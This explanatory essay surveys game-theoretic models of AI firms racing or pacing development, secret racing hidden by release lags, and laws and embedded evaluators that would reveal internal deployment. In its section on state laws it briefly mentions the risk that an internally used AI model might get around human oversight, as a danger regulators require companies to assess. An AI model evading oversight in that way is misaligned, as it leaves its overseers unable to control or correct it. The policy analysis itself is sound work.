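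Faster detection shortens this contest. With an average lag of 0.1, going second is worth 9.5 and going first 8.9, so a firm gains little by holding out, while each moment in which both firms continue lowers their payoffs as much as before. *Racing to Ruin* proves that once detection is fast enough, the technology passes the ceiling on average by at most the order of the average lag, in any equilibrium.

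The proven bound is loose, though. In the example, it applies only if the average lag is below about 0.054. With a lag of 0.01, it guarantees an average overshoot of at most 0.18, which still allows a disaster risk of up to 16%. For average lags between 0.054 and 15, the theory guarantees only that the firms will stop eventually if they survive that long.

### Doubt about whether the rival would ever stop

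So far, each firm has been sure that its rival would stop on hearing the news. *Racing to Ruin* then supposes that each firm is rational with probability $p$ and otherwise never stops. It measures trust by the odds $\ell = p/(1 - p)$.

Let $V_0 = 1/(r + \lambda + \beta)$ be the value of stopping beside a rival that never will. In the example it is 0.74, less than the 1.18 from racing. The difference is what a firm loses by stopping in vain. Whether that loss is worth risking depends on how the firms try to cooperate. One of them can stop first and wait for the other to notice, which pays if

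$$\ell \ge \frac{V_R - V_0}{V_S - V_R}.$$

Or both can stop on a date that each expects of the other. A firm is then tempted to keep racing until it has proof that its rival really did stop. If news is not too slow ($\omega \ge \beta$), it resists this temptation when

$$\ell \ge \frac{V_R - V_0}{1/r - V_W}.$$

With an average lag of 4 units, stopping together requires $p$ to be at least 6.9% and stopping first requires 30%. These thresholds divide trust into three zones:

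- Below 6.9%, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, even if both firms happen to be rational.
- Between 6.9% and 30%, rational firms may all stop at once or may all race forever, depending on what they expect of each other.
- Above 30%, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most the square of the higher threshold divided by the actual odds. If $p$ is 50%, that limit is 19%.

Faster detection moves the two thresholds in opposite directions. It makes stopping first more attractive, since a rational rival will respond sooner, but it also reduces the loss from waiting for proof, which can ruin a plan to stop together. In the paper's example, the odds that the rival is rational are 0.09, a probability of about 8%. The table gives the expected values at those odds.

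| Average lag | 4 | 1 | 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on the agreed date | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Ignore the date and wait for proof | 1.42 | 1.65 | 1.79 |
| Stop first, with no agreed date | 0.86 | 1.07 | 1.27 |
| Race forever | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

When the average lag in detecting a stop is 4 units, each firm does better by keeping to an agreed date than by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so the two can stop together. With a lag of 1, waiting for proof is better, but if both firms wait, neither ever gets it. Stopping first is also worse than racing, so the firms cannot cooperate. With a lag of 1/3, stopping first is better than racing, and cooperation is possible again. Cooperation fails when the average lag is between about 0.56 and 2.3 units.

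Cooperation returns in a different form, in which one firm has to stop while the other waits to see it stop. Two rational firms may still race to disaster if both hope to be the one that waits. At a detection lag of 1/3, the proven limit on the probability of disaster is 66%, and even instant detection lowers that limit only to 30%.

Very little is at stake at these odds, because both firms are rational less than 1% of the time and in every other case at least one of them races until disaster strikes. But the same reversal can occur when firms trust each other more. If the hazard rate is 0.6 and the other numbers stay the same, a firm that gives its rival a 37.5% chance of being rational can stop on an agreed date when the average lag is above 3.2 units. Between 3.2 and 2.0 it cannot cooperate, and below 2.0 it can gain by stopping first. At this higher level of trust, both firms are rational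 14% of the time, so a modest improvement in detection could do real harm.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The firms in the model all know the hazard rate, but AI companies disagree widely about the danger. A company that thinks the risk is small has no reason to stop, whatever its rival does. It looks to a more worried competitor exactly like the model's irrational firm, which never stops. Trust, as the term is used in the model, therefore has to include confidence that the rival sees the same danger, and detecting the rival's actions faster does not provide that.

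The danger also ends when development does. An AI model can be dangerous in use, including inside the company that built it, so some risk might remain after both firms had stopped. The August revision works out what happens if the hazard stays at its highest level forever. A firm that stops then avoids only further increases in risk, and the condition for the ceiling becomes

$$g(t, t) \le \frac{\lambda'(t)}{r + \lambda(t)},$$

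where $\lambda'(t)$ is the rate at which the hazard is rising. A severe but constant risk no longer stops anyone. Adding the same amount to the hazard at every level even prolongs the race, because firms that are likely to lose everything anyway have less to protect. In the market-share example, with a discount rate of 0.1, the right-hand side never reaches 0.4 while the left-hand side stays at 0.8, so the ceiling disappears.

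The assumption that the firms are identical matters too. Stafford and Trager (2022) model a leader and a laggard who can agree that the laggard will give up one kind of technology and the leader will share other discoveries. When the rewards for winning are high, they can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. The firms in *Racing to Ruin* start in equal positions and cannot trade anything, so the model can't show whether a leader would stop while a laggard was catching up, or what it might offer the laggard to stop as well.

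Adding competitors does not change the ceiling if every stop is immediately visible, because each firm that stops knows the rest will follow. The number of competitors does matter when detection is late. A firm with four rivals, each of which finds out independently, would have to wait about twice the average lag for the last of them to notice. *Racing to Ruin* analyses late detection only for two firms.

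Firms in the model also get more reliable news than any real company is likely to get, because there are no false reports of a stop and no firm can pretend to have stopped. A real company could announce a pause and continue in secret. To rule this out, a rival would need evidence that work was not happening, which is harder to find than evidence of a launch. But a company that had really stopped would want its rivals to know as soon as possible, and could open itself to inspection. The model leaves this out by fixing the rate of detection.

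The August revision defends the assumption that stopping is irreversible by arguing that a firm might find it too expensive to rebuild its teams and infrastructure. That argument fits a company that closes its research division better than one that postpones a training run. If firms can restart, the proof of the ceiling fails, because it assumes that a rival never resumes after stopping. The July version notes that threats to resume could then sustain a race beyond the ceiling or persuade firms to stop well before it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, studies firms that can pause and resume.

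## 2026: how a lag between internal and public models undermines mutual restraint

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, urged companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In a later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. They consider two firms that each choose a development speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed).

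In their model, the safety threshold is the highest level of capability that is currently safe. It rises at a fixed speed $g$, between zero and one, as safety research and institutions improve. A disaster can happen only when the frontier, the capability of the more advanced firm, is above the threshold. It would end both firms' profits for good, and its hazard rate never falls as the frontier moves further above the threshold. The risk comes from having the capability, so a pause doesn't remove it until the threshold catches up with the frontier. A firm's profit grows at the rate $\alpha$ with its own progress and shrinks at the smaller rate $\beta$ with its rival's.

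Racing means developing at full speed whatever happens. Under pacing, two firms that are level advance together at speed $g$, the same speed at which the threshold moves, and face no risk. If one falls behind, it develops at full speed to catch up, and the leader may slow down to let it.

### When pacing is possible

Suppose the hazard rate is a constant $\lambda$ above the threshold. If level firms race instead of pacing, both move faster by $1 - g$ and each firm's profit grows faster by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, so pacing is better for both if $\lambda$ exceeds that amount. If a firm's rival will race regardless, racing adds $(1-g)\alpha$ to the firm's profit growth, because its own speed doesn't affect the rival's. A leader therefore keeps racing unless $\lambda$ exceeds this higher figure.

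If $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, the discount rate $r$ is 3 and $g = 0.5$, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Between 0.5 and 1, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium but racing is not, because a leader would slow down even if its rival never did. A threat to race forever after any breach doesn't help below 0.5, because each firm would still rather race.

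Faster safety progress favours pacing. If $g$ rises to 0.8, the limits fall to 0.2 and 0.4. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost at full speed. The frontier then pulls away from the threshold only slowly, so a race is less dangerous.

The firms also have to start holding back early enough. If they are already above the threshold, they lose growth by waiting and remain exposed until safety catches up. With a hazard of 0.8, the paper's formulas imply that firms that are level with each other will wait only if safety catches up within about 0.1 units of time, and will otherwise race until disaster.

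### The hidden head start

So far, each firm has seen its rival's speed immediately, so speeding up was a noisy move. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm keeps a new capability internal for a fixed time $L$ before releasing it. During that time, rivals can't see the capability, and it earns nothing and adds no risk. Both firms know the lag exactly, unlike the firms in the previous section, which learned of a stop after a random delay.

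Suppose Alice's firm and Bob's firm are pacing, and Alice's secretly switches to full speed. Bob's firm finds out after a lag of $L$, when the first of the faster models is released. By then, Alice's firm is $L(1-g)$ ahead. Bob's firm starts racing too, but it can't go faster than Alice's, so the lead lasts until a disaster happens.

To see whether this pays, measure value from the first release that the decision can affect, in units of profit at that date. For a time $L$, Alice's firm competes with models that Bob's firm built while pacing. Its profit grows at the rate $\alpha - \beta g$, while discounting and the hazard reduce its value at the rate $r + \lambda$. After that, it competes with models that Bob's firm built while racing, and its profit grows only at the rate $\alpha - \beta$. Writing

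$$a = r + \lambda - \alpha + \beta g, \qquad b = r + \lambda - \alpha + \beta,$$

the value of racing in secret is

$$B(L) = \frac{1 - e^{-aL}}{a} + \frac{e^{-aL}}{b}.$$

Pacing forever is worth

$$P = \frac{1}{r - g(\alpha - \beta)}.$$

$B(L)$ rises with the lag, because a longer lag gives a larger lead. The longest lag at which pacing holds is the one that makes the two values equal:

$$L^* = \frac{1}{a}\,\ln\frac{\beta(1-g)\,\bigl(r - g(\alpha-\beta)\bigr)}{b\,\bigl((1-g)\alpha - \lambda\bigr)}.$$

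The formula applies when the hazard lies between the two limits. In the example with a hazard of 0.8, pacing is worth 0.4. Secret racing is worth 0.357 with no lag, and its value rises toward 0.435 as the lag grows, exceeding the value of pacing once the lag passes 0.35.

| Hazard rate | Longest lag at which pacing holds | Lead gained in that time | Extra profit from the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | None | – | – |
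| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 19% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 36% |
| 1 or more | Any | – | – |

The last column compares the firm's profit with what it would earn if its rival matched its capability. When the hazard is slightly above the lower limit, a small lead is enough to break the agreement. A higher hazard requires a larger lead to justify the risk. At a hazard of 1 or more, secret racing wouldn't pay even if the rival never found out.

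Pacing is not guaranteed even where these results show it is possible. At every lag, two level firms may also race because each expects the other to. A firm that slowed down alone would lose ground without reducing the risk, since its rival would still be pushing the frontier forward. Racing remains possible even at a hazard above 1, because the analysis with a lag covers only whether a firm would change its plan at the start, while the stricter test used earlier also covered what a firm would do if it were already ahead.

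The units are illustrative and can't be converted into weeks. If one unit were a year, a discount rate of 3 would mean firms valued a dollar of profit next year at five cents. If firms discounted at 10% a year, a unit would be 30 years and the longest lag at a hazard of 0.8 would be more than ten years. Neither case is realistic for an AI company, so the table can't show whether real gaps of several weeks or months are short enough.

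### Which delay matters

The lag combines three delays: in what rivals can see, in profit and in risk. Only the first delay affects $L^*$. The other two postpone the results of racing and pacing equally, so they cancel out when a firm compares these strategies. A company could therefore keep its usual release schedule without endangering pacing if rivals learned sooner how fast it was developing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and track its internal progress.

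Rivals would need to know how fast the company is advancing, but not how its models work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and that independent auditors check the figures. In their illustration, a company that starts pacing cuts the share of computing power it spends on capability research from 64% to 19%. If the share jumped back to 64%, rivals would have warning before any new model came out.

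Faster safety progress would also let firms tolerate a longer lag. With a hazard of 0.6, raising $g$ from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the longest tolerable lag from 0.09 to 0.28. Fudenberg and Koh treat $g$ as fixed, but companies can influence it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. If pacing firms moved computing power into safety research, they would make their own agreement easier to sustain. A firm that raced in secret might move computing power out of safety research, which would slow the safety progress on which both firms rely.

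### If hidden models speed up research

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, an unreleased model has no use, but AI companies already use such models in their research. The consequences worked out here and in the next subsection are not in Fudenberg and Koh's paper.

A firm that raced in secret would soon have better models than its rival and could use them to work faster than the rival could at full speed. Its lead would then exceed $L(1-g)$, and might keep growing after the rival found out. Firms would gain more from cheating, so pacing would require a shorter lag.

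As a rough check, suppose hidden models make the cheating firm 20% faster than full speed until its rival notices, after which both race at ordinary full speed. The longest lag at which mutual restraint holds falls from 0.35 to about 0.15 at a hazard of 0.8, and from 0.61 to 0.22 at a hazard of 0.9. The hazard above which secret racing never benefits a firm, however long the lag, rises from 1 to 1.4.

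Early access to one new AI model may give a firm only a small advantage. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in their own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested a 60-day wait in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. The wait delayed superintelligence by only about four months, because research continued with the previous AI model, which was only slightly behind. But a firm that raced in secret while its rival slowed down could end up several models ahead, which would be worth more than a head start with one.

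Leads may also shrink. In Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower learns from the leader and closes about a tenth of the gap each month. If rivals can catch up that quickly once a lead becomes public, cheating is worth less than Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies. Gan bases this rate on the AI Futures Project's judgments about how long a follower would take to catch up, not on measurements.

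Useful hidden models would also give companies a reason to lengthen the lag. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear answer about whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and a fifth expected public release. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, also expects the lag to grow. Preparing a model for the public takes effort that could go into research, and powerful releases may provoke the government or the public. As progress accelerates, a lag of the same length will also hide more capability.

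The lag that matters for an agreement is therefore the longest time a cheating firm could hide its progress, which may be much longer than the usual time before a release. Patel proposes that companies be allowed to use a model to build a successor only after the model has been public for at least 90 days. If companies obeyed this rule, hidden models would contribute as little to research as Fudenberg and Koh assume.

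### Why the permitted lag may shrink over time

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, $L^*$ stays the same while the firms pace. Gan studies a pause between two countries in which the time available to respond shrinks. The follower starts six months behind. If it secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. But computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a country that cheats later can work faster. If the follower waited one year before resuming, it would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and if it waited two years, 5.7.

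Each country can pay for monitoring that detects cheating at a random time. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 from cooperation, 3.2 from cheating without a response and 1.0 from an open race. If $q$ is the chance of detection in time to respond, cheating doesn't pay when

$$3.2(1 - q) + 1.0q \le 2.5, \qquad q \ge 0.32.$$

Monitoring has to become more intensive as the time to respond shrinks. At the cost Gan assumes, monitoring is worthwhile only while the countries have at least 6.9 months to respond, which is the case until about month 19 of the pause. Halving the cost extends this to nearly month 32.

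The payoffs are invented. A cheater with a 32% chance of being detected still has a 68% chance of success. Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader gives the follower a decisive advantage. In the same calibration, the leader would still be first to build an AI better than human experts in every field, even if it did not restart until the planned end of a three-year pause. So cheating would not be decisive if all that mattered were reaching that goal first.

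### If hidden models are dangerous

Fudenberg and Koh's pacing firms release each model exactly when safety has caught up with it. Until then, their internal models are ahead of the threshold by up to $gL$. This is harmless in the paper because only released models create risk. If internal models also created risk, firms would have to keep those models level with the threshold and release them later than safety alone would require. Pacing would still be possible, but both firms would earn less.

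If hidden models were also dangerous, cheating would be even less attractive, because a firm that raced in secret would face the danger from the first day but wait until $L$ for any extra profit. In the example, if a model is as dangerous inside the company as it is after release, secret racing is worth less than pacing at every lag once the hazard exceeds 0.5. Even with the 20% gain in research speed, this holds at hazards of 0.6 and above. Taken alone, the paper's assumption that hidden models are harmless therefore makes pacing look harder to sustain than it would be if they were dangerous.

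This deterrent works only if the firm recognises the danger, and some of that danger may arise before anyone uses the model. In the baseline of *Agreements Have a Clock*, half the hazard comes from training stronger models whose properties nobody yet knows. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) adds that outsiders have little oversight of internal models and that more capable hidden models would be more attractive to thieves.

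A firm that believed its internal models were safe would have as much reason to cheat as before, and its rival would bear part of the risk without knowing about it. A disaster could then happen before the release that would have revealed the race.

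## 2025–2026: laws and outside evaluators that would reveal internal deployment

A company that races in secret keeps its advantage only until somebody finds out. Laws and outside evaluators could make that happen sooner, but the effect depends on who finds out. A regulator that receives a confidential report may be able to stop the company, but the move is still silent for a rival that never sees the report and so keeps to its old plans.

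The table shows whether each rule covers internal use, when the company has to report and who learns of it. The entries on enacted law come mainly from *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026). Those on the three bills before the US Congress come mainly from *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The last two rows describe voluntary arrangements.

| Rule | Covers internal use? | When the company reports | Who learns of it |
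|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, signed September 2025 | Yes, for large developers | Every three months; safety incidents within 15 days | A state office |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | Yes, for large developers active in New York | Every three months; safety incidents within 72 hours | A state office |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, in effect since August 2025 | Partly | In detail only at market release; serious incidents at any stage | EU regulators |
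| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, in its definition of risk | Through risk disclosures, incident reports and audits | A federal regulator and outside verifiers |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Its approval rule applies to releases | Before release | A federal regulator and outside verifiers |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Yes | Before internal use | Government evaluators inside the company |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes | Continuous access | METR, then the public, with redactions |
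| OpenAI's four assessors | Within an agreed scope | Continuous access within that scope | The assessors, then the public, with redactions and possible delays |

No rule in the table makes a company tell its rivals when it starts using a model.

### What enacted law leaves out

Kwon and Casper trace most of the gaps to product regulation, which assumes that a company develops something and then sells it. Both state laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a company must publish a transparency report only when it releases a model. Separate clauses cover internal use. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it assesses the risk that a model used internally might get around human oversight, and must regularly send the state a summary of those assessments.

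Competitors can read the framework, but the California Legislature's *SB 53* makes the summaries confidential and exempts them from the state's public records law. From 2027, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, a state office will publish a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information on safety incidents. A rival could not tell from the report whose model was involved, and some of the incidents would be almost a year old.

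Even the regulator may learn of a new model late. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it. If a company reports every 13 weeks and starts using a model at a random point between reports, the chance that a report falls due within six weeks is 6/13, or 46%. The state would therefore learn of such a model from the company's announcement slightly more often than from a report. Because the summary covers risks, the company need not say in it how capable the model is. Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either state for checking the summary.

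It is also unclear when internal use begins. Both state laws require a company to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word. A model can move from experiments to daily work with no single deployment date. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes every day in February. By March it may be much more capable, though no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure.

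They suggest two kinds of trigger. A law could apply once a company relies on a system for important work, which matches the danger well but depends on what the company reports. Or it could apply once the system has used a set amount of computing power, which is easier to verify but a poorer measure of risk. The second trigger would also help rivals hold each other to an agreement, because it would establish when a silent deployment took place.

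The EU's AI Act exempts research before a product reaches the market, but it counts a company's own use of a system as putting it into service. The Code of Practice asks signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life but lets them decide which risks are acceptable. For a model that never leaves the company, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's procedures. They can ask for more, but they first have to know there is something to ask about. New York partly solves this problem by requiring large developers to register every two years, which identifies the companies but not their internal models.

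### Three bills before Congress

A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have let the Department of Energy demand a company's code, training data and model weights. But its ban on deploying a system without complying applied only when the system left the developer's custody. MIRI objected in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that, without a duty to disclose, the government couldn't know before release what companies were building.

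The three bills of late 2026 would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None had become law by early December. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it, and would have overridden some new state laws. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place but sets no binding federal safety standards.

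The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. If the bill does not also restrict internal use, it could make secrecy more attractive, because release would become slower and more expensive while a company could start using the same model internally without approval.

The SAFE AI Act avoids that problem by having government evaluators test models before both internal and external deployment. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Companies still would not see each other's models, but a company that trusts the regulator to stop rivals from cheating might hold back anyway.

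The draft's sponsors want it to move quickly. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes emergency powers to stop models that pose an immediate danger, which would apply almost immediately. Most other measures would start 18 months later, so not before mid-2028 even if Congress passed the bill now. Kwon and Casper note that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has set March 2028 as the company's goal for a true automated AI researcher. If OpenAI meets that goal, the limits on automated research would take effect after such a researcher already exists.

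A smaller bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how well AI systems develop their successors, according to the Office of Congressman Whitesides. Knowing the trend would help the government decide when to act, but would be less useful for catching one company that has departed from it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The companies have also voluntarily given outsiders some access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

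OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

Rivals often care most about the dates in such a report. If METR published a long study of a model's behaviour but had to remove the fact that the company had used it since spring, the public would learn a great deal about safety, but competitors would still misjudge the race. A delay has a similar effect because it adds directly to the detection lag. Even if companies can redact or delay reports, evaluators remain useful to rivals because they can also report that a company has slowed down, which is hard for the company to prove by itself.

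METR now works inside both companies, so it could in principle compare their pace without showing either company the other's models. Its agreements would have to allow this, and both would have to believe the result.

Either company could also end its arrangement. In September, before both announcements, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) signed a coalition letter warning the Senate that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow. The letter called for mandatory independent examination of models before internal as well as external deployment. The same month, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objected that companies ran their own safety tests or chose the outsiders who ran them. An evaluator may hesitate to publish unfavorable findings if it wants the company to invite it back.

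Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argued that the law should require independent monitors in every such company. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

### A wait before the model can help build the next

Disclosure shortens the time a move stays silent, and a waiting period reduces what the company can gain in that time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a model is used for research, which he would make a legal requirement for much stronger models. He compares the wait to the control rods that keep a nuclear reactor from running out of control.

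In the earlier example, a hidden model that made research 20% faster for 15 weeks gained its company 21 days of research. A 60-day wait would leave 45 days of sole use, worth 9 days of research, and a 90-day wait would leave 15 days, worth 3. The company could recover the lost time by postponing the release, because the wait begins when training ends, whether or not anyone outside knows about the model.

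A wait can also let rivals learn about a model before it contributes to research. If Mythos Preview had finished training on 24 February, the date by which Anthropic had the model, a 60-day wait would have lasted until 25 April, more than two weeks after the announcement. Rivals would have had time to respond, although they could not have tested a comparable model until June.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. In the same example, this would reduce the gain from 21 days to 18, and the wait for Mythos Preview would have ended four weeks before the announcement. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, less than a third of the delay from a 60-day wait.

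The pledge is public, but outsiders cannot see whether Anthropic complies with it. The pledge covers only research aimed at making future models more capable, so staff may presumably use the new model for safety research or ordinary engineering from the first day. An engineer who speeds up the company's training software is arguably doing both capabilities research and ordinary engineering. Rivals would need someone inside the company to tell them how Anthropic classified such work.

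A domestic law would also not require foreign developers to wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Dario's essay a step in the right direction but expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

### Objections to disclosure

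One objection is that such rules favour large companies, which can spread the cost of reports and auditors over more sales. These companies may also help write the rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated served the company's business interests and could forestall stronger regulation.

The usual answer to the cost problem is to exempt small companies. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws use revenue to decide which developers count as large, and require only those developers to report on internal use. This works badly for hidden models, because a company with nothing to sell yet, such as Safe Superintelligence, could stay below any revenue threshold however powerful its internal models became. A threshold based on computing power alone would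 be harder to avoid and would still exempt most small firms.

Companies also worry about their secrets. Kwon and Casper accept that reports could reach competitors through transparency laws or security breaches, and both state laws let officials share reports with other parts of government. Kwon and Casper reply that regulators in banking, nuclear power and medicine have long seen confidential material. American nuclear plants, for instance, have resident inspectors with access to live monitoring data. This is a good argument for telling regulators more, but the same confidentiality keeps rivals uninformed.

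A third worry is that rivals would react badly to accurate information. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's patent race, firms that hide their progress take longer to file, so openness could lead to earlier releases. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams that know they are level take no precautions. Better security would not help, because the harm comes from what rivals learn through intended disclosure.

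But those results concern how far each competitor has come, whereas an agreement on pace depends on how fast each is moving. An evaluator could confirm each month that a company had kept to the agreed pace without publishing anything about how good its models were. Unless someone broke the agreement, neither company would learn its position in the race. These reports would also reveal few secrets, because a competitor can't learn a training method from them.

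If the agreed pace is half of full speed, a company that cheats for 15 weeks before its rival finds out gains seven and a half weeks of full-speed development. With accurate monthly checks, it gains about two. Nobody has measured the longest detection lag that sustains pacing between real companies, so it is unclear whether a two-week gain is small enough. The companies would also have to agree on how to measure speed. The reversal in *Racing to Ruin* shows that modestly faster detection can make cooperation harder.

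Publishing the details late is a weaker remedy. Delay protects secrets, because a training method loses commercial value over the months, but it also makes the disclosure less useful as a warning. A full account of a model, published six months after a company began using it, would help the public judge the company's conduct, but a rival that was holding back would have needed to be told in the first month, even if only in one sentence.
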